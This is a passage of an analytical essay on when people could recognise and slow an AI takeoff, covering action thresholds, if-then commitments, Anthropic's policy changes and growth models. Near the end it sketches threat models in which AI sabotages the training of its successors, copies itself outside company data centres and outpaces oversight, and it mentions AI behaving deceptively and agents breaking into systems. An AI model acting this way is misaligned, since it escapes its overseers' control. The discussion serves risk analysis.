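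Everyday life gives their view some support. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, Smith writes that most people use AI daily but still commute, sit in front of computers and collect their pay much as before. Employment has not changed much, and slightly more people drive long-distance trucks than a decade ago. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people like him, who see AI as a normal technology, look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Mara and Joel could therefore follow the news equally closely and still disagree about which parts count as evidence.

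But calm markets are reassuring only about dangers that depend on people adopting AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need companies to redesign their factories first. In Alexander's account of Yudkowsky's position, governments can delay self-driving cars by withholding approval, but a catastrophe can happen without approval. Slow adoption could even hide the danger by suppressing the economic boom that Christiano expected to serve as a warning.

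### Noah Smith's different question

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Smith says that people should stop organising the debate around whether there will be one. He is mainly answering people who want to slow AI down so that safety research can catch up. He argues that if an explosion happens once AI passes some threshold, halving the rate of progress would only delay it, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which he considers impossible. He thinks safety research would fall behind immediately once an explosion started.

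Smith also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the progress people already see, or that the two would be easy to tell apart. In about three years AI has gone from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an explosion. If this pace continues, he expects AI to be superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. Joel could be right that there will be no takeoff and still face most of what Mara fears. On Smith's view, the first sign would be further steady progress, and a more dramatic sign might never follow.

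He also doubts that AI's economic effects will be smooth. Businesses adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, so each use can bring rapid local change. A gradual rise in capability could then lead to a series of sudden changes in particular industries, each with little warning.

Smith is probably right that slowing down doesn't remove a threshold, but he underrates what a few years could do. In the earlier invented example, people missed a twelve-month window by two months. If AI progress had run at half speed from the start, the window would have lasted 24 months. Even if the evidence had also come half as fast, so that agreement took 16 months instead of eight, responding would still have taken six, leaving two months to spare. That wouldn't guarantee that the response worked, and Smith could say that anything short of a halt would fail. But he thinks a slowdown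 is possible if people become frightened enough, so it matters whether they have good reason to be frightened early.

### What outsiders would see

Even a gradual takeoff could begin inside a company, out of public view. At that stage, neither Christiano's test nor the market indicators Hanania watches would show it. Naam's measures would show it only if the companies published them. Naam says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report, and he calls the redaction irresponsible.

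Optimists can reply that companies have disclosed a good deal anyway. OpenAI published month-by-month figures on its internal research and later updated them, and Google released a similar chart for a single period. Anthropic gave METR extensive access. Ball reports that Anthropic also said, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Companies have reasons to reveal this information, since they need investors and customers. And if a takeoff also needs many more chips and data centres, it will be harder to hide than one that needs only better software.

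But publication hasn't brought agreement. Ball writes that METR's report made some people in AI safety feel physically ill, while others doubted its rigour. The report also came out about a year after the acceleration it describes began. A year's delay might not matter much in a takeoff that lasts as long as Reed expects, but it would use up all of a twelve-month window.

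## The case that action need not wait for agreement

Mara and Joel could slow down together despite their disagreement because each was above their own threshold for acting. If sensible thresholds are very low, even people who disagree far more than they do could act together, and much of the evidence they are waiting for wouldn't change what they should do. But a threshold depends partly on whether slowing would still work, so it can rise while people argue.

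### The price of a late start

The simple rule for setting a threshold took for granted that a slowdown works. To drop that assumption, let *p* be the probability that a takeoff has begun, *s* the chance that slowing works if it has, *L* the loss that a successful slowdown avoids and *C* the cost of slowing, which people pay whether or not they were right to worry. On average, slowing avoids a loss of p × s × L. That exceeds the cost if

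p > C / (s × L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose slowing costs 1 and the avoidable loss is 40. These numbers and all the probabilities in the examples below are illustrative. If slowing has a 50% chance of working, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 40), or 5%. Once that chance falls to 10%, the threshold rises to 1 / (0.1 × 40), or 25%.

If Joel puts the probability at 10%, he should support slowing at first and oppose it later, even though he hasn't changed his mind about AI. New evidence of a takeoff won't necessarily raise someone's estimate enough to meet the later threshold. Suppose a colleague starts at 5%, right on the early threshold, and then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if a takeoff has begun. The colleague's estimate rises to 17%, so he is more worried than before but short of the 25% now required. The report would have to be more than six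 times as likely in a takeoff to raise his estimate to 25%.

People can also agree about the probability but disagree about the rest of the formula. If slowing has only a 2% chance of working, it prevents a loss of at most 0.8 on average and causes a loss of 1, so it isn't worthwhile even for someone who is certain that a takeoff has begun. Noah Smith, who thinks that anything short of a complete halt would only postpone an explosion, could accept Mara's probability and still reject her policy.

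### What waiting can buy

The formula compares slowing now with never slowing, but people can also wait and decide later. Suppose everyone will know for certain after one period whether a takeoff has begun, but by then the chance of success will have fallen from 50% to 10%.

Slowing now is worth 20p − 1 on average, where p is the probability of a takeoff. People who wait lose nothing if there is no takeoff. If there is one, they slow down late and gain 0.1 × 40 − 1, or 3, so waiting is worth 3p on average. Slowing now is better if 20p − 1 is greater than 3p, which means p must be above 1/17, or about 6%.

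Someone who puts the probability at 1% expects to lose 0.8 by acting now and to gain 0.03 by waiting, so they wait. Someone at 10% expects to gain 1 by acting now and 0.3 by waiting, so they act. Both are rational, and they may disagree only about the probability. People at 10% and 90% disagree much more, but both should act now.

It may seem odd that the offer of perfect information raises the threshold only from 5% to 6%. The information is worth little because it arrives when people can no longer do much with it. Real evidence would be worth even less, since people could still dispute it, so the threshold would be somewhere between those two figures. But the result depends heavily on how far the chance of success falls during the wait:

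| Chance that slowing works after the wait | Slow now if the probability of a takeoff is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 25% | 9% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% |

If waiting does no damage, anyone who is unsure whether a takeoff has begun should wait until they know. Joel can therefore reasonably wait if he thinks a slowdown will be almost as feasible next year as it is now. This gives him a reason to support preparations that would keep a later slowdown feasible, such as tools for pausing work in data centres. If these preparations raised a later slowdown's chance of success from 10% to 40%, someone who sees a 15% chance that a takeoff has begun, and who should otherwise act now, could reasonably wait. Mara would want the same preparations in case she failed to persuade him.

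### Reasons to hold back

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on a stretch of wilderness. If people can't undo the building and will later learn more about what they would lose by it, leaving the land alone has extra value because it keeps both choices open. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

Mara can say that AI beyond human control is like the lost wilderness, so people should slow down to keep their options open. But a slowdown might also be hard to undo. A government agency with the power to stop research could outlast the reason for creating it, and a company that gave up its lead might never get it back. In 1996 Charles Kolstad examined both kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but there is also a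 reason to wait, because nobody can recover money spent on equipment for cutting them. So irreversibility by itself doesn't favour either side, though it does favour slowdowns that are easy to reverse, such as those that expire unless somebody renews them.

Slowing also delays the benefits of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that an explosion could bring medical cures and new manufacturing technology years or decades sooner, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions much longer healthy lives. The loss from slowing would be greatest if Mara is right, because a real takeoff would deliver these benefits soonest. If that loss is 5 in a real takeoff and 1 otherwise, the early threshold rises only from 5% to just over 6%, but someone who valued the lost benefits at 20 or more would never choose to slow.

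Critics may also distrust the arithmetic because a large enough loss seems to justify anything. If the loss is 4,000 instead of 40, the early threshold is 0.05%, and almost any suspicion would justify slowing. However, a loss that large also counts against slowing if slowing could cause it. Suppose a slowdown adds one percentage point to the chance of the same catastrophe, perhaps by letting a more reckless rival take the lead. The expected loss from slowing is then 1 plus 40, and the threshold is about 2%. A larger loss would hardly lower the threshold further. Much of the argument is then about whether slowing is safer.

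False alarms are another drawback. If people's probabilities are accurate, slowing down at exactly 5% will be unnecessary 19 times out of 20. The protection may justify that many false alarms, but the public could see them as a string of mistakes and ignore the next warning. A short, inexpensive slowdown would damage public trust less, though it may also be less likely to work.

### Promises that depend on evidence

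Joel might refuse to slow down today but agree to do so if he saw particular evidence. A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated observation occurs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI companies in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and, if necessary, delay development or release until it does.

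Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model would have to keep determined users from getting that help and terrorists from stealing the model. If it couldn't do both, it shouldn't even store the model. He thinks this policy could appeal both to people who expect the capability soon and to people who expect it very late or never. The first group would expect it to bring important protections before long, and the second would expect to do little more than run some tests. Transformer notes that a group of prominent researchers proposed a similar blueprint for governments, which matches possible developments to policy responses.

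The same bargain could work for a takeoff. Suppose Mara and Joel agree on a marker that would appear in 90% of takeoffs and 5% of the time otherwise. Joel starts at 1%, so he prefers to wait, and he expects the marker to appear only about 6% of the time. If it does, he rises to 15%, which is above the early threshold of 5%. Mara, starting at 50%, would rise to 95%. They would still be 80 percentage points apart, but both would favour slowing. Because each had promised publicly, each would also know what the other was supposed to do.

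But the marker has to appear early. If the chance of success has already fallen to 10% by then, the threshold is 25%, and Joel, at 15%, would rather break his promise. Karnofsky recommends acting when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near instead of waiting until it is clearly present. He reasons that tests are usually easier than the real task, so they are better at showing that a model is far from dangerous than at showing exactly when it becomes dangerous. A model may also do badly on a test because the testers didn't prompt it well, or do well because it memorised similar problems.

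A conditional commitment moves the dispute from whether a takeoff has begun to what would count as one, ideally before anyone knows whom the answer will hurt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this kind of ignorance among the opportunities that may disappear early. Joel is more likely to accept a fair marker while he doesn't know whether he or Mara will be ahead when it appears.

People may still be too quick to explain away a marker when it appears. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' goals. It argues that AI has now met or nearly met them all and that companies should pause. The post is a fair warning about how easily people get used to things. But its conditions were chosen with hindsight, and people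 in 2020 might have chosen others, so a commitment that people actually wrote down is a better test.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

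Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause even if rivals did not. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It kept its recommendations for the industry but said it couldn't commit to following them alone.

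In terms of the formula, Anthropic was claiming that pausing alone is unlikely to work and has a large downside, so the threshold for a lone pause might be above 100% even if the threshold for a joint pause is 5%. The argument is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, when the company already had rivals.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations involving highly capable models. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, and it must delay until it can do the same. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably when a slowdown would matter most. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate,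 but it did not commit to doing so, so Joel can't rely on it to pause.

People disagree about how much of a promise the old policy was. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when the company's employees said the policy bound them to the mast. Another comment argues that people who can change a commitment at any time haven't committed to anything. Karnofsky replies that he always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that there has been far less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped. He also says his earlier writing generally discussed escape clauses. His 2024 paper does suggest one, which would let a company stop complying if someone who isn't complying is close to building a more capable model.

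Karnofsky is right that his own paper had an escape clause, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's policy had one. Employees and outsiders could reasonably have read the original policy as a promise to pause even if other companies didn't. The episode is evidence that a company may drop a voluntary commitment before keeping it starts to hurt its business. It is weaker evidence about commitments that regulators enforce on every company. Karnofsky also proposed these, and they would remove Anthropic's stated reason for backing out.

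Acting alone can be worthwhile if it persuades others to follow. In Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Zvi likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the frontier also encourage its rivals to race.

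### A marker that kept moving

Anthropic's policy also contains perhaps the clearest attempt by a company to say in advance what a takeoff would look like from inside. Version 3.0 set the marker at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers soon noticed that this could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. In April the company explained that it meant the pace.

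It revised the marker again in July. The latest version, 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets two alternative conditions. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
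- It is plausible that AI's automation of research caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, for example.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. If training resources, adjusted for better algorithms, normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold (nine times nine), not 18-fold.

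The July revision also dealt with a case that Mara and Joel could have argued about for months. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI doubles it, so the pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count as meeting the marker, because the trend might continue. Mara could object that if AI's contribution kept growing after whatever was slowing progress stopped getting worse, the acceleration would appear quite suddenly. The company says the marker is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

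It was better to discover these ambiguities before the marker appeared, but by the autumn of 2026 it was close. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace is just short of a doubling, and its guess that AI caused most of the acceleration easily meets a standard of plausibility. Joel could reply that 1.9 isn't 2, or that METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks. Mara could reply that the earlier period METR used for comparison already included some help from AI, so the true increase was larger. These questions are much narrower than whether a takeoff had begun, and more data could settle some of them.

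However, Anthropic had already weakened the consequences of crossing the line by the time it made the line more precise. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the line, at least one outside reviewer must examine any risk report that the company publishes with significant redactions. The company has to delay development only in the two situations involving competitors.

Companies can evidently take small steps before anyone agrees that a takeoff has begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a policy proposal about the speed of AI research and the release of dangerous models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, in late November the company also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models and postponed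 training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei described as proactive rather than a response to a particular risk.

### When success looks like a false alarm

Suppose Joel, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff has begun, supports an early slowdown that has a 50% chance of working. By his estimate, there is a 90% chance that no takeoff has begun, a 5% chance that one has and the slowdown stops it, and a 5% chance that one has and the slowdown fails. The first two cases look the same to him, because nothing dramatic happens in either.

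If nothing happens, Joel can rule out only the possibility that there was a takeoff and the slowdown failed to stop it. The probability that there was ever a takeoff to stop falls from 10% to 5 out of 95, or about 5.3%. So a successful slowdown makes him slightly more doubtful that he needed one. If the slowdown has to work again in a second period with the same odds, and nothing happens then either, the probability falls to 2.7%. That is below the 5% threshold, so he would vote to end the slowdown, even if it was the only thing preventing a takeoff.

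Mara would have to point to evidence that the slowdown hadn't suppressed, as scientists could after the ozone treaty by measuring the chemicals it restricted. For AI, researchers might run small, contained experiments on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Anthropic's marker partly allows for this, because the company can act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. But Joel can dispute an expectation much more easily than an observation, and after an early slowdown Mara would have little else to show him.

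## How much time a takeoff would leave

The twelve-month window in the earlier examples was invented. Growth models give some idea of how long a real window might last by estimating how long AI progress could keep accelerating before the models break down. But people could lose the ability to slow AI well before that point, or keep it for longer.

### The standard model

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* takes its model from the economics of innovation:

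dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and E is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to read:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

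While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also supplies more labour. If the software runs twice as efficiently, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If it becomes more capable, each AI researcher contributes more. The paper assumes that E rises in proportion to A here too, though it acknowledges that this assumption is questionable. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β).

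Progress therefore speeds up as software improves if the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1. Growth stays at a steady rate if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Ramez Naam expects that growth would slow down even with AI doing the research.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The 90% intervals for the three areas are wide, running from 0.727 to 2.094, from 0.380 to 2.708 and from 1.069 to 3.212, and the first two include values too low for an explosion.

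The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually take λ to be at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. But an estimate that capped λ at 1 would probably give a lower β too, because historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either exponent. The estimate of r could still be too high, because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. It could also be too low, because most estimates ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run.

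Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. It is easy to confuse with the returns ratio because both have their threshold at 1 and both equal 1.39 with these estimates. They differ when β isn't close to 1. If λ were 3 and β were 2, the returns ratio would be 1.5 and Ord's r would be 2.

### From a ratio to a number of months

With the central values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software advances now take to double the efficiency of AI training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the doublings kept getting shorter forever, infinitely many would fit into 19 months, and software quality would rise without limit as that point approached.

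The answer depends heavily on r. This table gives the same formula's results for other values of r, with β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| Returns ratio (r) | Pace has doubled after | Pace is ten times as fast after | Curve becomes vertical after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 33 months | 60 months | 67 months |
| 1.2 | 17 months | 31 months | 34 months |
| 1.39 | 9.5 months | 17 months | 19 months |
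| 1.9 | 5 months | 9 months | 10 months |

In every row, the pace doubles halfway through the total time and reaches ten times its starting level 90% of the way through. Anthropic's marker for a dramatic acceleration requires a doubled pace, so if the pace had not already risen before AI took over the research, the marker would appear no earlier than the halfway point.

However, the model's first month begins when AI takes over all AI research, while the intervention window begins when self-acceleration does. People might have months or years of partial automation before the model's first month, and if they used that time well, they would be in a better position than the table suggests.

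They might also have less time than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes progress starts at today's pace. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) per day, and AI uses about half a million on a task that would take a researcher a day. That would be equivalent to a workforce of about 20 million researchers, or between two million and 200 million after allowing for error. The leading companies now employ thousands. If AI became as good as top researchers at today's running costs, progress would presumably jump before any feedback began.

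A shortage of chips could slow a takeoff, because researchers need chips to run experiments. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

### What forecasters expect

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but they left open how large the acceleration would be. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the acceleration many times with different guesses about three inputs: the initial jump in pace when AI takes over the research, the returns to further research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance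 that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

These probabilities rest on a lot of guesswork. To estimate the limits of software, the researchers interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain and had others review the answers. In a later discussion, one author acknowledged that the uncertainty about those limits is far wider than the range used in the simulation. A wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions.

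Davidson has since worked with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) to extend the analysis to hardware. They find that an explosion is possible in principle even if some research tasks remain hard to automate, as long as automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. An explosion that relied on hardware would probably leave people more time at first, because better chip designs improve AI only after years of manufacturing and construction.

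The team behind AI 2027 has changed its mind mainly about when a takeoff would start. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, from an "Automated Coder" to superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put that milestone about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates slightly earlier.

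A later start gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't lengthen the takeoff itself. If AI speeds up research less before the takeoff, Joel will have less acceleration to notice.

### Why growth may never become vertical

The standard formula treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company has to train and test a new system before that system can do any research. Ord argues that this delay, the generation time, determines whether growth can become vertical.

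If each round of AI improvement takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so AI can't improve infinitely by that date, however large the gains are. It could do so only if the rounds shortened towards zero quickly enough. Rounds that take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on would still take infinitely long in total, but infinitely many rounds would fit into two years if the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before.

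In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If this pattern continues, their speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. If we change his example so that no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings take three years and nine months in total. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is sixteenfold annual growth. That is still extremely fast, but speed never becomes infinite.

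Ord thinks each generation of AI will probably take some minimum time to produce. AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but that would soon stop helping unless the model improved too. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Companies could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training new ones, though nobody knows how far that can go. Ord suggests that progress might accelerate from human speed to machine speed, continue at a steady but faster growth rate, and then level off as AI approached some limit.

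A rising growth rate doesn't by itself imply a date when the curve becomes vertical. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth rate could keep rising by 10 percentage points a month indefinitely, and the measure would still be finite on any given date.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get a similar result by adding a fixed deployment delay to the standard model, so that the amount of research labour depends on how good the software was, for example, three months earlier. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, stops the curve from becoming vertical.

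But the delay doesn't make growth manageable. With a three-month delay and the central values, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had become 100 times better would be about 10,000 times better roughly six months later and 100 million times better roughly six months after that.

Ord also cautions that AI could be dangerous without runaway growth. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, a response that took a year would arrive after a decade of ordinary progress. Ord worries about competition as well, since a rival three months behind the leader would have two and a half years of ordinary progress to make up, which would encourage everyone to race.

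### When improvements arrive at random

The discussion so far has assumed that every doubling comes exactly on schedule. Li and colleagues instead model improvements, which they call ideas, as arriving at random. Each idea multiplies AI capability by the same amount, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as capability grows. An explosion still happens if and only if r is above 1, but its date can now vary a great deal, depending on how much each idea raises capability.

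The table gives their results for the central values of λ and β. Here "explosion" means the point at which growth becomes vertical.

| Effect of each idea on capability | Average time to explosion | 5% to 95% range | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
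| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If a takeoff depends on hundreds of small ideas, lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out, but if it depends on a few big ones, the date depends largely on how soon the first few arrive. A takeoff that depends on a few big ideas therefore takes longer on average but is also more likely to be over within a year. Li and colleagues caution that this comparison depends on how they matched the starting speeds. They also stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody has a direct way to measure the size of an idea.

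The date becomes easier to predict in absolute terms as it approaches, but the relative uncertainty never shrinks. If each idea produces one doubling, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and there is a 95% chance that at least 2.15 times that wait remains.

If people need twelve months to respond and want a 95% chance of finishing in time, they have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 12 / 2.15, or about 5.6 months. The illustration begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so by that standard they are too late from the start.

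Starting then would still be worthwhile, because the response would be ready in time in 86% of cases. By the same formula, the chance falls to about 64% if Mara and Joel start after the first doubling. If they don't agree until the second doubling, which comes eight months in on average, it falls to about 35%.

If they needed only three months to respond instead of twelve, they could wait until after the fourth doubling, which comes about a year into the takeoff on average, and still have a 95% chance of finishing. They would then have time to argue for eight months.

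All of this assumes that people know r, which they don't. Li and colleagues also try a range of values that matches the first of the three intervals, 0.727 to 2.094. Over that range, there is a 74% chance that r is high enough for an explosion. If it is, a version of the model without random arrivals gives a median time of 17 months, with a 15% chance that the explosion takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. Joel can therefore accept the model and still think there may be no explosion, or a slow one. Mara can reply that half of the explosions take less than a year and a half, and that nobody will know in advance whether theirs will be fast or slow.

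### The end of the curve is not the deadline

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. In October 2026, Li and colleagues noted that the world's population was still finite. The 1960 curve had described the past fairly well, but it was a poor guide to when the trend would end.

A vertical curve can even be harmless, depending on what it measures. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. That number becomes infinite if the AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, but the AI may still be unable to do other kinds. So the date a curve becomes vertical isn't necessarily the deadline for acting.

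The intervention window depends on how much slowing can still achieve. Suppose people halve the number of AI researchers working on new capabilities, perhaps by moving the rest to safety research. Li and colleagues show that removing a constant share of this labour only delays an explosion, which supports Noah Smith's claim that slowing merely postpones one. But the delay can be long. With λ at 1.40, halving the labour makes the remaining time 2.6 times as long. In the 19-month example, that adds 31 months if done at the start, 16 if done once the pace has doubled, and only three if done once the pace has increased tenfold.

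In this model, slowing a takeoff gains less and less time as the takeoff proceeds, until too little remains to respond at all. There is no single moment at which slowing stops working.

Restricting computing power would have much the same effect as moving researchers to other work. In Ord's version of the model, research labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so halving the chips available for AI research halves the labour. But once software efficiency had doubled, half the chips could run as many AI researchers as all of them did before.

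To keep growth steady, people would have to tighten the restriction as AI improved. Li and colleagues calculate that 47% of the AI workforce would have to be doing something other than capabilities research by the time AI was ten times as capable, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as capable. If experiments need more and more computing power, restricting chips would work better than this, and people could have much longer to slow the takeoff.

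Conflict or secrecy could also shorten the time available. If one country expected another to gain a decisive military advantage from an explosion, it might threaten or launch an attack to prevent it, and the two would then be unlikely to agree on a slowdown. If a company hid the acceleration until its progress was twice as fast, nine and a half of the 19 months would pass before its rivals and the government began to argue about it.

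People could also lose control of the AI itself. An AI with goals of its own might sabotage the training of its successors, or copy itself onto computers outside the company, where pausing the company's data centres wouldn't stop it. Slower growth wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Li and colleagues give an example in which AI capability grows at a steady rate and almost the whole workforce eventually moves to oversight, yet oversight keeps falling further behind. People could lose control before AI does all of its own research, so the time to slow a takeoff could run out before the model's first month.

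## How fast evidence would bring differing views together

Much of a takeoff could pass before people agree that it has begun. How much depends partly on how far apart their views are at the start and partly on how quickly evidence arrives, both of which can be measured on the same scale using log-odds.

### The gap that evidence doesn't close

Suppose Mara thinks there is a 50% chance that a takeoff has begun, while Joel thinks there is a 1% chance. Her log-odds are 0 and his are about −4.6. After a thousand reports that they interpret the same way, their log-odds will still be 4.6 apart, because each report adds the same amount to both.

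Their probabilities can come close only near 0 or 1, where a large difference in log-odds is a small difference in probability. The table shows how these probabilities change as evidence for a takeoff builds up.

| Total evidence (units of log-odds) | Mara | Joel | Percentage points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 2.3 | 91% | 9% | 82 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| 6.8 | 99.9% | 90% | 10 |
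| 9.2 | 99.99% | 99% | 1 |

At first, the evidence moves their probabilities further apart. Mara goes from undecided to fairly sure, while Joel goes from dismissing the idea to thinking it unlikely. He may look stubborn to her, although the evidence has multiplied both their odds by the same factor. The gap between their probabilities stays at least as wide as it was at the start until Joel reaches 50%. Evidence against a takeoff would bring their probabilities together much sooner, because Joel is already close to 0.

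If evidence arrives at a constant rate, Joel reaches any given probability later than Mara by

lag = gap in log-odds / evidence per month.

One unit of evidence is an observation about 2.7 times as likely in a takeoff as otherwise. If one unit arrives each month, Joel is 4.6 months behind Mara. If only a quarter of a unit does, he is a year and a half behind, longer than the twelve-month window in the earlier example.

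Extreme doubt adds less delay than one might expect. If Joel started at 0.1% instead of 1%, he would need only another 2.3 units. Doubling the flow of evidence would halve his lag however sceptical he was.

Joel might also be ready to act before Mara. If he would act at 5% and she would act at 90%, he needs about 1.7 units of evidence to get there from 1%, and she needs 2.2. When Joel reaches his threshold, he still thinks a takeoff is very unlikely, while Mara is at 84% and wants to wait.

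### How soon an ideal observer could tell

In a real takeoff, evidence would build up faster over time, because acceleration gets easier to see as it goes on. Li and colleagues calculate how soon someone in nearly ideal conditions could tell accelerating progress from steady progress, using the model in which equally large ideas arrive at random. The average wait between ideas stays the same if progress is steady, and shrinks by a fixed percentage with each idea if progress is accelerating.

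The observer sees every idea and knows the exact time between one idea and the next. They also know the normal rate of ideas, how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating, and when the acceleration would have started. After a number of ideas chosen in advance, they decide once whether progress is accelerating. The question is how many ideas they need to see to keep the chance of a mistake at 5% or less, whether or not progress is accelerating.

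For small ideas, the answer is approximately

n = 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3),

where ℓ is how much each idea adds to the logarithm of the rate at which ideas arrive. With the standard model's central values, an idea that doubles AI capability makes ideas arrive 31% faster, so ℓ is 0.27. An idea that raises capability by 1% makes them arrive only 0.39% faster, so ℓ is about 0.0039.

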